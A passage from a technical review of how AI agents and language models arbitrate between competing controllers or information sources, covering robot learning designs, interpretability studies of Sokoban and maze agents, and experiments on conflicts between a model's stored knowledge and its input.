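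A third controller is Pavlovian, meaning that it produces approach or avoidance in response to cues in the surroundings that predict something good or bad. It draws the robots towards doorways and away from areas without satellite positioning. The robots add its influence to the mixture with a fixed weight, so the design arbitrates only between the other two controllers. *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (Guidi, Shan and colleagues, 2026) outlines the same architecture and pairs its two main learning systems with the brain regions that carry their prediction errors.

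Shan and colleagues compared four designs, averaging the learning curves over 40 simulations. In the test, four robots searched a grid of 24 × 36 one-metre squares for a radio beacon, and succeeded once they could locate it to within half a metre. The robots trained for 1,200 episodes of up to 800 steps.

| Design | Model-free values | Model-based values and arbitrator | Pavlovian cues |
|---|---|---|---|
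| Basic | Yes | No | No |
| Basic with cues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Arbitrated | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Both designs with a planner reached a stable policy sooner than those without, and the full design was the fastest, at about 200 episodes. The weight on planning rose during training in both. It levelled off at a lower value in the full design, apparently because the cues kept robots out of areas where the model-free controller predicted poorly, which made that controller more reliable.

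Arbitration therefore did better than the model-free controller alone. None of the four designs used only the planner, so we don't know whether arbitration did better than the planner alone. None used both controllers with a fixed weight either, so the faster learning could come entirely from the planner's extra updates. Running the same robots with the weight held at its average value would show whether adjusting it helps.

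Some engineered systems combine planning and stored knowledge without weighing how reliable each is. *Importance of prefrontal meta control in human-like reinforcement learning* describes how the board-game program AlphaZero alternates between learning a policy without a model and improving that policy by searching ahead. This works well partly because the rules of a board game give the search a perfect model, so there is less need to check whether its forecasts are reliable.

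### What triggers a handover

| Design | Trigger | Source of the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted options | Choosing again is worth more than continuing | Current value estimates |
| Option-critic | A stopping probability for each situation | Value comparisons during training |
| Metacontroller | A switch that reads the residual stream | Predicting demonstrated actions |
| Reliability-based arbitrator | A gradual shift in weight | Counts of past prediction errors |

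Comparing values is closest to a plain contest of strength, because an option's value is in effect its strength in the competition for control. A switching cost adds a separate variable, whether the option is already running. Reliability is entirely separate from the proposals. The metacontroller's switch is harder to classify because it depends on whatever the network learned to extract from the residual stream.

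The designs would respond differently if someone blocked square 6 while the corridor robot was heading for the door. With interruption, the robot would keep pushing until its estimate of the door option's value fell below the value of choosing again. An option-critic agent that was no longer learning would keep its existing stopping probability for square 5, which might be close to zero. A metacontroller trained only on demonstrations with clear routes would have had no examples of when to abandon a blocked one.

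A reliability-based arbitrator would detect the fault on the first failed step, because the robot would not arrive where the planner predicted. But it would respond only by shifting weight from the planner to the stored values. If those also favoured stepping right, the robot would keep pushing against the obstacle.

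## Do networks trained as one system develop competing controllers?

Networks with no built-in router, skills or switch can still behave as if they contained several competing controllers. Researchers have examined the internals of some of these networks and found beliefs, plans, goals and learning signals, but none of the studies below has shown two complete controllers and a separate variable that sets how much weight each one gets.

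### Planning-like choices from model-free training

*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) trained a recurrent network, whose activity carries over from one step to the next, on a version of the two-step task in which planning was more useful than in the original. Although the training method was model-free, the network's choices showed the pattern that researchers normally take as a sign of planning.

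Jane Wang and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the prefrontal cortex works like such a network. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) explains that slow model-free training sets the network's weights, after which the network can learn a new task quickly through changes in its activity alone. These two kinds of learning don't compete for control, because the weights stay fixed while the network learns the new task.

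*What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) tested the idea that the agent's activity stores a belief about which task it is facing. One environment had two levers, only one of which ever gave a reward. The researchers trained a comparison agent, wiping its memory between episodes but telling it, after the first episode, which task it was in. It learned about as well as the agent with a memory and ended up behaving similarly. The memory therefore seems to have needed to provide only the identity of the task, at least in environments with only two possible tasks.

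A belief of this kind could produce planning-like choices in the two-step task. Suppose one coloured screen gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the agent initially considers each equally likely to be the better one. It chooses option A, reaches the blue screen by a rare transition and wins. Its belief that blue is the better screen rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. If training has linked that belief to choosing B, the agent switches to B as a planner would, but without working out where B leads.

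The choices alone can't show whether the network looks ahead or has learned a fixed response to each belief. Miranda and colleagues raised the same possibility for their monkeys. Either way, the experiment shows one system that behaves like a planner, rather than a planner competing with another controller. Researchers later extended this kind of network so that its activity could also update its policy from imagined experience, which lets planning improve the policy instead of competing with it.

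### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent in the following studies, called DRC, is a recurrent network with three layers that run three times before each move. Its developers trained it by model-free reinforcement learning, which means they gave it no model of the game.

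In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict the agent's future moves from its activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Both did far better than probes that received only the board, and their predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets.

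To test whether the agent uses these plans, the researchers designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route when they made these changes to the last layer's activations.

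| Route they tried to change | Vectors from the probes | Random vectors of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's path | 80.6% | 4.1% |

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test on hard levels from a standard collection. Changing the planned direction of a box changed the agent's move as intended 49% of the time, or 82.5% if any of the alternative directions counted. When the researchers stopped intervening, the agent usually replaced the worse plan with a better one.

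A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), identified much of the mechanism. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid out like the board. In 59 of them, the numbers represent parts of a route. For example, a high value on a square in a "right" channel means the agent will push a box right when it reaches that square. Erasing what these channels had carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

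The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, a few squares at a time. If a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last steps, which lets another route take over.

Routes can also compete directly. When a box can go down or right from the same square, the two directions inhibit each other until the stronger one suppresses the weaker. In a level with two equally good routes, the network settled on one within two steps. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. They found the same kind of competition in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

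This is competition by mutual inhibition, as in the circuits that some neuroscientists propose for selecting actions. The route channels don't store a route's length, but a shorter route usually wins because it connects the box to a target sooner. By exploiting this, the researchers could make the agent take the longer of two paths. However, this isn't arbitration between controllers, because the competitors are routes within one planner, and the strength and timing of their signals determine which wins.

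### What does extra thinking time do?

The Sokoban agent might still have a fast, greedy controller that acts before a slower planner has finished. The effect of extra thinking time seems to support this. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues gave the agent six extra steps at the start of a level, during which the board stayed the same whatever move it chose. This raised its success rate by 4.7%. On the levels it solved only with the extra steps, the agent pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

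But the early push could come from an unfinished plan. When Bush and colleagues gave the agent five thinking steps, the plan they decoded with probes matched the agent's later actions steadily better. The channels that determine the next move also get their information from the route channels. The simplest explanation is that the agent acts on whatever plan it has so far, and that more time improves the plan.

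The agent could still have a separate reactive controller. It solved some levels after the researchers erased its stored routes, and the remaining channels hold some simple information for choosing moves. But nobody in these studies isolated a component that proposes moves by itself and that the planner overrides. So far, the evidence favours a single process that refines its output over two competing controllers.

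The agent also gives itself extra time. It sometimes walks in a circle and returns to the same square without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points with every step. Most of these detours begin in the first five steps of a level. When the researchers forced the agent to wait for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early detours disappeared. They also retrained the agent with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, and it then stood still for some of the time it would have spent walking in circles.

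Pacing is the closest thing to arbitration in these studies, because the agent in effect chooses between acting on its plan and improving it. Finishing a level earns 10 points, so a two-step detour that loses 0.2 points is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than 2 percentage points. The cost–benefit rule for planning is based on the same kind of comparison. Training could have produced a policy that paces when this is worthwhile without the agent ever making the comparison.

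It isn't clear what triggers the pacing. The plans scored 51% for accuracy when a detour began and 68% at the same points in other episodes. But the researchers measured accuracy by comparing each plan with what the agent did later, and that information isn't available to the network when the detour begins. The trigger must be something else that accompanies a poor plan, such as a gap in the route or the number of steps since the level began. By contrast, *Looped Actor* (2026) builds looping and halting into the policy and tests the design on Sokoban and other tasks.

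During training, the benefit of forced thinking time grew for about 200 million steps on hard levels and then held steady, while on medium levels it slowly declined. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the agent gets better at judging when to think, so forcing it to wait adds less. In an animal, a similar decline might look like the growth of a habit.

### A maze agent drawn to cheese and to a corner

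In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When they later put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied what determined where it went.

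In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner separated at some point, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model that used three distances correctly predicted whether it would do so in 82.4% of cases. The agent was more likely to reach the cheese when the straight-line distance from the fork was shorter, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps along the path. The results were mostly consistent across more than a dozen agents trained with the cheese in regions of different sizes.

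About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. Replacing their activations with those from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Setting a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value often drew the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself drew the agent more effectively, so the 11 channels were probably not the only ones involved.

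The researchers also built two steering vectors. The cheese vector was the difference between the activations in a maze with and without cheese. The corner vector came from comparing a maze with an altered copy in which the agent could reach a point higher up on the right.

| Vector | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | No increase in moves towards the cheese | Fewer moves towards the cheese |
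| Corner | More moves towards the corner | No decrease in moves towards the corner |

Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects at once. This suggests that the network processes the two attractions at least partly separately. Mini and colleagues conclude that it pursues multiple goals depending on the context.

The results don't show that the attractions come from two controllers. A dissociation like the one in the rat lesion experiments would require removing each attraction and finding the other intact. Subtracting the cheese vector often made the agent behave as if there were no cheese and head towards the top right. But subtracting the corner vector didn't weaken the attraction to the corner, so nobody showed that the attraction to the cheese remains without it.

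Two attractions that follow fixed rules could also explain the context-dependence. Suppose the corner always attracts the agent with a strength of 2, and the cheese with a strength of 12 divided by its distance. The agent then heads for the cheese when it is 4 squares away (strength 3) but for the corner when the cheese is 12 squares away (strength 1). Its apparent goal changes although the rules stay the same. The cheese vector also seems to change what the network detects in the maze, not how much weight it gives to cheese it has detected. The maze agent is therefore best described as one function of the input with at least two partly separable influences.

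### Reward prediction errors in a language model

A language model can learn from rewards that appear in its prompt without changing its weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave the open-weight model Llama 3 70B a simplified two-step task. The model chose left or right to reach one of two states, then chose again for a reward. Each of the 100 runs lasted 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven. The 70-billion-parameter model often learned the best choices, while a version with 8 billion parameters stayed close to chance.

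The researchers compared three explanations of the larger model's choices. A learner that updated stored values and included later rewards fitted best, with an error score of 2,729. One that used only immediate rewards scored 2,864, and one that repeated earlier choices scored 5,745, which was worse than chance.

They then trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream and looked for features that behaved like temporal-difference errors, which are reward prediction errors that include the value of the next state. The best match, in the 34th of 80 layers, had a correlation of 0.58 with the fitted learner's errors. It jumped when the model received an unexpected reward or reached an unexpected state. Setting this feature to zero made the model perform worse and made its choices less like the learner's. As a control, they turned off the feature in that layer with the weakest correlation,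 which did not make the choices less like the learner's.

The effect of turning the feature off is stronger evidence than the correlation, which leaves about two-thirds of the feature's variation unexplained and was the best match selected from many candidates. The researchers also found similar features when Llama had to predict a simulated learner's moves in a grid task. Turning off four of these features reduced Llama's accuracy, while turning off control features had little effect.

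None of this shows that model-free learning was competing with planning. The three explanations did not include a planner, and the main version of the task had no rare transitions that could have revealed one.

In another experiment, which involved no rewards, Llama read a random walk through a network of 15 named points, arranged in three clusters, and predicted each next point. A temporal-difference method can learn which points tend to follow each other over several steps, and its errors had a correlation of up to 0.60 with features in Llama. The correlation was at most 0.18 for state prediction errors, which measure how surprising each single step is under a learned map.

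An arbitrator that followed the reliability rule would need to track both kinds of error. Demircan and colleagues found good evidence for one and much weaker evidence for the other, and they did not test whether either affects how the model weights different strategies. Their results show that a learning signal influences the model's choices, but not that the model has two controllers.

### A changing weight, but in a model of people

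In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to improve an equation for human choices. They grouped the sparse-autoencoder features of Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, into 270 sets, each made up of features that responded to similar text, and had another language model describe what each set did.

For the two-step task, they first found people whose choices Gemma predicted better than the standard mixture of planning and stored values did. They gave GPT-5.2 the behavioural data and a summary of the feature sets linked to this advantage, and asked it to suggest what the standard equation was missing. A second agent turned the suggestions into code.

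The resulting equation replaces the fixed weight on planning with one that changes from trial to trial:

w = σ(a − bU − cV + dL + eO)

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. U is the uncertainty about where each first choice leads, V is a running average of the size of recent reward prediction errors, and L is how many times in a row the person has made the same choice. O is 1 if the person failed to respond on the previous trial and 0 otherwise. The remaining letters are constants fitted to each person. For example, if a is 1, c is 2 and the other terms are zero, w falls from 0.65 to 0.35 as V rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

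With a positive c, large reward prediction errors therefore reduce planning, whereas under the reliability rule they increase it. The uncertainty term matters mainly at the start, because U falls from 0.083 to about 0.017 after ten typical experiences of each first choice, and to 0.002 after a hundred.

The researchers tested the equation on people whose data they had not used to develop it. They measured its fit with AIC, a score where lower is better and each fitted parameter adds 2 points.

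| Equation | Parameters | Data set with 206 people | Data set with 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard mixture | 5 | 268.77 | 478.29 |
| Developed from behaviour alone | 18 | 268.73 | 473.53 |
| Developed with Gemma's features | 24 | 262.45 | 465.95 |

The equation developed with Gemma's features did best, but this result depends on the penalty for complexity. BIC, another common score, adds a penalty for each parameter equal to the logarithm of the number of trials, which is about 5.5 points in the data set with 206 people. Converted to BIC, the scores in the table are 347 for the new equation and 286 for the standard one in that data set, and 562 and 498 in the other. Lower scores are better, so the standard equation would do better than the new one in both.

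Even the better AIC score can't be credited to the changing weight, because the new equation also added lapses of attention, forgetting and several rules for repeating or switching choices. The equation developed from behaviour alone also had a weight that changed with prediction errors, so the idea didn't depend on looking inside Gemma.

The weight in Sun and colleagues' equation describes how people might balance planning and stored values. They did not measure it in Gemma's activations. A language model's features can suggest a hypothesis about human arbitration even if the language model has no arbitrator. The study therefore provides evidence about a cognitive model of people, but does not show that Gemma contains two controllers or a changing weight between them.

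## What decides the answer when a language model's sources conflict?

The knowledge stored in a language model's parameters can conflict with its input. Given the prompt "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", the model can copy the false statement and continue with "Google", or draw on its stored knowledge and continue with "Apple". Nobody built a component to choose between the two, so researchers have to study the model's answers and activations to work out what determines which answer it gives.

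### Tracing the contest to a few attention heads

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave 10,000 prompts like this one to GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, and a similar set to Pythia-6.9B, which is about 60 times larger. The false word beat the true one in 96% of cases in GPT-2 and 70% in Pythia.

To find where in the model the two words competed, the researchers multiplied the residual stream after each layer by the model's final matrix. This method, the logit lens, gives the logits that "Apple" and "Google" would have if the model stopped at that layer, though it can mislead in early layers. They applied the same matrix to each attention head's output to measure how much the head raised one word's logit relative to the other's. In GPT-2, the copied word's logit began to rise above the other's after the fifth layer, and attention heads contributed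 more to the gap than the feed-forward networks did.

Several of GPT-2's 144 heads copied "Google" from the first sentence. Two heads in the last two layers accounted for about 70% of all the opposition to the copied word. Surprisingly, these two heads also read from "Google" and lowered its logit, rather than promoting "Apple".

Removing both heads cut the share of true answers from 4.1% to 0.7%. Multiplying their attention to "Google" by five raised it to 50%. In Pythia, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to 50%.

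An example with invented logits shows how this can work without raising the logit of the true answer, "Apple". Suppose copying adds 5 to "Google", memory adds 3 to "Apple", and the two heads subtract 0.5 from "Google". "Google" then wins by 4.5 to 3. If the heads' effect is multiplied by five, they subtract 2.5, and "Apple" wins by 3 to 2.5.

### Do the heads suppress falsehoods or copying?

Heads that lower "Google" might be responding to a false statement, or they might lower any word the model is about to copy. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested which by making the first statement true, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". If the heads responded only to false statements, boosting them should do no harm here.

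Boosting the heads made the models less accurate when the prompt contained a true statement. GPT-2 gave the true answer less than 90% of the time with a fivefold boost, and less than 70% with a tenfold boost. Pythia also fell below 70% with a tenfold boost, often continuing with "the" or "also" instead. When the prompt contained a false statement, boosting random heads in the same layers by up to ten times mostly left GPT-2 copying the false word, so the original effect does depend on these particular heads. But they seem to suppress copying in general, because an arbitrator that weighed sources by their accuracy would not have suppressed a true statement.

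Campregher and colleagues also found that 62% of the GPT-2 prompts contained the true answer in the subject's name, as "Microsoft Office 2007" does. With a tenfold boost, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71% of those prompts. In the other prompts, it gave the true answer only 23% of the time and neither candidate 45% of the time. So once the heads had suppressed the false word, GPT-2 was often copying a different word from the prompt rather than recalling a fact. Pythia relied less on such hints. In prompts without them, boosting still raised its share of true answers from about 30% to 40%.

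### Where the result failed to generalise

A second replication, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025), found a flaw in the original data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that the model completed correctly without the false statement, but GPT-2's top prediction was correct for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. After Dotsinski and colleagues filtered the prompts again, the main findings held in both GPT-2 and Pythia.

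These results held much less well in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model of about Pythia's size. One head strongly favoured the copied word, while the opposition to it was spread across many heads. Intervening on the most influential heads raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Either the choice between answers depends on more heads in Llama, or the logit lens misses the heads that determine it.

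Rewording the prompt increased how often GPT-2 chose the true word by about as much as boosting the heads had. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the unfinished second sentence with a question, "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". Without any change to its activations, GPT-2 chose the true word in 50% of prompts instead of 5%. The two sets of prompts were not identical, but the difference is far too large for that to explain it. A half-repeated sentence makes the model likely to repeat the rest, so the original experiment partly measured how GPT-2 completes a repetition.

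Combining the question with boosted heads reduced the false answers to only 175 of 4,329 prompts. The model gave neither answer on about 1,400 prompts, as one would expect if the heads suppress a word without supplying another.

The heads' effects also depend on the topic. In GPT-2, boosting them made true answers outnumber false ones for cars, computers and telecoms, where product names often begin with the company's name, but not in the other categories. In Pythia, Campregher and colleagues found a head that favoured the copied word when the answer was a place and the true word when it was a language. Its average effect was close to zero, so a researcher ranking heads by average effect would have overlooked it.

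### When a document contradicts memory

People who use today's chat models are more likely to meet this conflict when they supply a document. Earlier experiments with documents seemed to contradict each other. In one, models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, while in another they followed the document about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that researchers had been comparing different situations, in which different things decide the winner:

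- The model sees a document and a question. The quality of the document matters most.
- The model has already given its own answer when the document arrives. The strength of its memory matters most.
- The request specifies which source to use. The wording matters most.

To test this, Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 factual questions, such as who directed a film, and added a sentence asserting a wrong answer. The study used monthly Wikipedia page views for the subject to estimate how often the fact appeared in each model's training data. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence. "Obscure" subjects are the least-viewed third and "famous" subjects are the most-viewed third. The last column comes from a separate test with 100 of the questions.

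| Model | Document alone, obscure | Document alone, famous | After own answer, obscure | After own answer, famous | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

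When the models had answered first, each unit of log-popularity cut the odds of following the document by 31% to 40%, depending on the model. With natural logarithms, one unit is a 2.7-fold rise in page views. For a model that follows the document 90% of the time, a 31% cut lowers the odds from 9:1 to 6.2:1, so it follows the document 86% of the time. If a subject has 100 times as many page views, the cut applies about 4.6 times, and the model follows the document about 62% of the time.

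Popularity is an indirect measure of memory. Without a document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so for many obscure subjects they may have had no firm memory to compete with the document. The analysis also didn't adjust for whether the model's own answer was right or how well known the false answer was. Gemini's result is fragile because it loses statistical significance when the analysis counts answers that followed neither source.

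The evidence for the claim about document quality comes from the earlier studies, since these experiments used only one kind of false sentence. Llama doesn't fit the scheme neatly, because it resisted the document for famous subjects even when it had not answered first. A few of the false answers were absurd enough to account for some of this resistance.

Where the model's earlier answer appears in the conversation also matters. GPT-5.5 followed the document 98% of the time when the user's message mentioned the earlier answer, but 84% of the time when that answer appeared as the model's own turn. The two prompts were worded slightly differently, but they used the same earlier answer and the same false sentence.

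An explicit instruction had the largest effect. When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five followed the document essentially every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, they followed the document between 6% and 71% of the time. The stored fact and the false sentence stayed the same, so the instruction is a good candidate for a variable that sets the weight of each source. But Jeripity Venkata measured only the models' answers, so an instruction could also work earlier, by making the model less likely to extract an answer from the document at all.

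### A blue banana

A picture can also contradict a model's memory. In a vision-language model, a vision encoder turns an image into a series of vectors, called image tokens, which a language model processes along with the text. The model may answer "yellow" when a user shows it a blue banana and asks what colour it is. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 493 images of objects in unusual colours. They wanted to know whether the models failed to detect the colour or detected it but didn't use it.

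Probes could detect the unusual colour as early as a tenth of the way through the language model, with an AUC above 0.86 in every model tested. (AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random example with the property higher than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.) The probes' confidence was almost the same whether the model went on to favour "blue" or "yellow". The activations for a blue banana also differed from those for an ordinary one by about as much when the model failed as when it succeeded.

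Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models encode the colour but fail at arbitration, meaning that a later part of the network gives memory too much influence. Their evidence makes it unlikely that the encoder misses the colour in most failures, but the claim about arbitration is harder to support.

A probe can read the image's colour well even when the model answers with a different colour from memory. This can happen without the model reweighting the two sources. If the image adds 2 to the logit for "blue" and memory adds 3 to the logit for "yellow", "yellow" wins because its total is higher. The researchers also acknowledge that their probes might be detecting something that accompanies the colour rather than the colour itself.

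The paper gives most emphasis to a correlation of 0.847 between a model's success rate and the gap between the two logits at the final layer. But it defines success as a higher final logit for the colour in the image. The gap therefore almost determines success by definition, and the correlation is little more informative than finding that teams with a better average goal difference win more matches. It also covers only seven models.

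Their measure of success may also have misclassified many images. By final logits, the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2 succeeded on 58% of the images, but in a later experiment on 293 of the same images, its accuracy before any intervention was 83.6%. The model may therefore have been able to report the colour correctly for many of the "failures" in the first analysis, which could explain why the colour was equally readable in successes and failures.

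### What patching and steering add

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues then used activation patching on nine of the models, with 100 images each. At one layer, they replaced the activations for the blue banana with those for an ordinary yellow one. Replacing them at every position flipped 60% to 84% of the answers from "blue" to "yellow". Replacing them only at the last position, where the model produces its answer, flipped 0% to 1%.

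The full replacement shows that the answer depends on what those activations contain, but not how the model resolves a conflict, because the replacement removes the conflict. After the patch, the model is in effect processing a yellow banana, which agrees with memory. This explains why none of the 900 patched runs flipped from "yellow" to "blue".

The null result at the last position may depend on the choice of layer. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, patched the last position of Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the models in the banana study, while it answered questions about where objects were in an image. Patches up to layer 19 had no effect, but patches from layer 20 on changed the answer. The banana study patched this model at layer 18, so the colour may not have reached the last position yet, although the two tasks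 differ.

Steering improved accuracy by at most 3.8 percentage points. The researchers either computed a steering vector from altered and ordinary images and added it at every position, or used a sparse autoencoder to make a similar but more selective change. The largest gain was in InternVL2, where steering corrected 14 of about 48 failures but made 3 correct answers wrong. The gain is small partly because the model was usually right without steering.

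The layer at which steering worked is more informative than the size of its effect. In InternVL2, steering worked best at layer 3 and did almost nothing at layer 26, near the point where "blue" typically overtakes "yellow". Boosting the image evidence early helps if that evidence was too weak to beat memory. If a later process were discounting evidence that was already strong enough, one might expect a change near that process to help more. The results therefore fit a contest decided by strength of evidence at least as well as they fit failed arbitration.

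### Several routes to one answer

A model can also have several ways of finding an answer within its input. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how models answer questions about lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea". They found three routes:

- The positional route remembers which clause the question is about and retrieves the answer from that place in the list.
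- The lexical route looks for the clause that contains the name in the question.
- The reflexive route follows a direct pointer to the answer word.

All three routes normally lead to the same word, so the researchers used patching to make them lead to different words. In a second list, Ann came second and loved pie, and the question was about her. They took the activations from the last position of the model's run on this list, just before it retrieved its answer, and inserted them into a run on the first list. The positional route now led to "jam", the second item in the first list. The lexical route led to "ale", which Ann loved in that list, and the reflexive route led to "pie".

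In lists of 20 clauses, the positional route determined the answer almost alone at the beginning and end. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring clauses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues modelled this with an equation that calculates a logit for each clause by adding three terms. The positional term is a bell curve that gets wider towards the middle of the list, while the other two each add a weight to a single clause. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the equation's predictions scored 0.95 against the model's probabilities. A rule that used only position scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all clauses as equally likely. The same general pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

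This is a weighted mixture, but much of the change in the balance comes from changes in the signals rather than in their weights. Suppose the positional route has 10 points to distribute. At the start of a list, it might put 8 on the right clause, beating a lexical signal of 4. In the middle, it might spread the points evenly over five clauses, so that each gets 2 and the lexical signal wins, even though the positional route's weight hasn't changed. The routes also interact in ways that a plain sum leaves out. For example, the lexical signal gets stronger when it points near the positional one and weaker when it points near the reflexive one.

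Cui and colleagues showed models three coloured squares in a row and asked them to name the colour of one from its position relative to another. They found a main route and a backup for information about the order of the squares. Most of this information came from the vision encoder, which spread it over the background as well as the squares. Swapping only the tokens for the left and right squares did not reliably change the answer, but swapping them together with the surrounding strips of background did.

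The researchers then removed the order from the encoder's output. Accuracy fell substantially but stayed above chance, and exchanging only the squares' tokens in the middle layers now changed the answer. The language model had rebuilt the order itself. The second route matters most when the first fails, but no separate component has to detect the failure. If both routes contribute to the same answer, removing the stronger one makes the weaker one's effect visible.

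### One bad example among eight

Parts of the input can also conflict with each other. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, gave four models a few solved arithmetic problems with an unknown operator, such as "4 ? 3 = 7", and asked them to solve a new one. The models could not answer from memory, because only the examples showed what the operator meant. The researchers then changed one example to follow a different rule, such as multiplication.

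Across this task and a similar one with invented words, a single bad example reduced accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points and as much as 58. Accuracy fell even when there were also seven good examples. In the arithmetic task, when the bad example turned a right answer from Qwen3-4B into a wrong one, the wrong answer followed the bad rule 81% of the time, so the mistakes were not just random.

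How much damage the bad example did depended on its position in the list, although every example carried the same amount of evidence. Probes could decode both rules from the early and middle layers, but a preference for one of them appeared only in the late layers. Jiao and colleagues looked for attention heads that attended unequally to the examples and whose output changed most when the favoured example was wrong. They also looked for late heads whose support for the right rule dropped most. Masking up to ten heads of either kind improved accuracy by as much as a relative 11%, but by less than 5% in two of the four models. Masking random heads made accuracy slightly worse.

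Unequal attention is closer to a separate weight than most of the evidence above, because an example's place in the list affects how much it counts, whatever rule it supports. But the weights apply to pieces of evidence for one answer, not to controllers that could each produce an answer alone.

### Context against weights during training

Training can determine which source a model relies on before anyone uses the model. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) examines transformers that develop the ability to learn from examples in their input, then lose it as training continues and a strategy that relies more on the weights replaces it. In the paper's mathematical model, the two strategies help and hinder each other's development. The network acquires the context strategy faster, but the other strategy suits the training data better in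 the long run.

The outcome depends on those data. When the researchers made the example in the context match the item in the question exactly, the weights lost their long-run advantage and learning from context persisted. The usual shift from a flexible strategy to a more fixed one resembles what happens when rats are overtrained. However, this contest determines which strategies the network has, whereas arbitration concerns how much each counts towards a particular answer.

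### What predicts the winner?

The wording of the task mattered most among the variables compared in Jeripity Venkata's experiments. Changing the instruction shifted how often models followed the document by 29 to 94 percentage points, while the difference between obscure and famous subjects was at most 31 points. The two effects also combine. When instructed to use its own knowledge, Llama still followed the false sentence for 56% of obscure subjects, compared with 27% of famous ones. For Claude, the figures were 12% and 0%.

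The answer also depends on the candidate words. Ortu and colleagues found that models chose the true word more often when it was similar in meaning to the false one, and that this effect was larger in larger models.

Larger models don't consistently favour either memory or the input. In the iPhone task, GPT-2 answered from memory in 4% of cases and the much larger Pythia in 30%. With pictures, larger models followed the input more. The smaller InternVL2 gave the colour in the image in 58% of cases, and a version with 26 billion parameters did so in 87%. For Qwen2-VL, the figures were 75% with 7 billion parameters and 96% with 72 billion. A larger model probably stores facts more firmly and also extracts more from its input, so greater size can strengthen either source. Models also differ in more than size, since Llama 3.1 8B answered from memory half as often as Pythia.

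These experiments did not vary how accurate a source had been earlier in the conversation, which is what matters under the reliability rule. A researcher could give a model several documents that it can recognise as wrong, then one about an unrelated fact, and see whether the last document has less influence than it would alone. A positive result would not by itself show that the model arbitrates, because the earlier errors might also change how it processes the last document.

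## What decides whether a language model answers, reasons first or declines?

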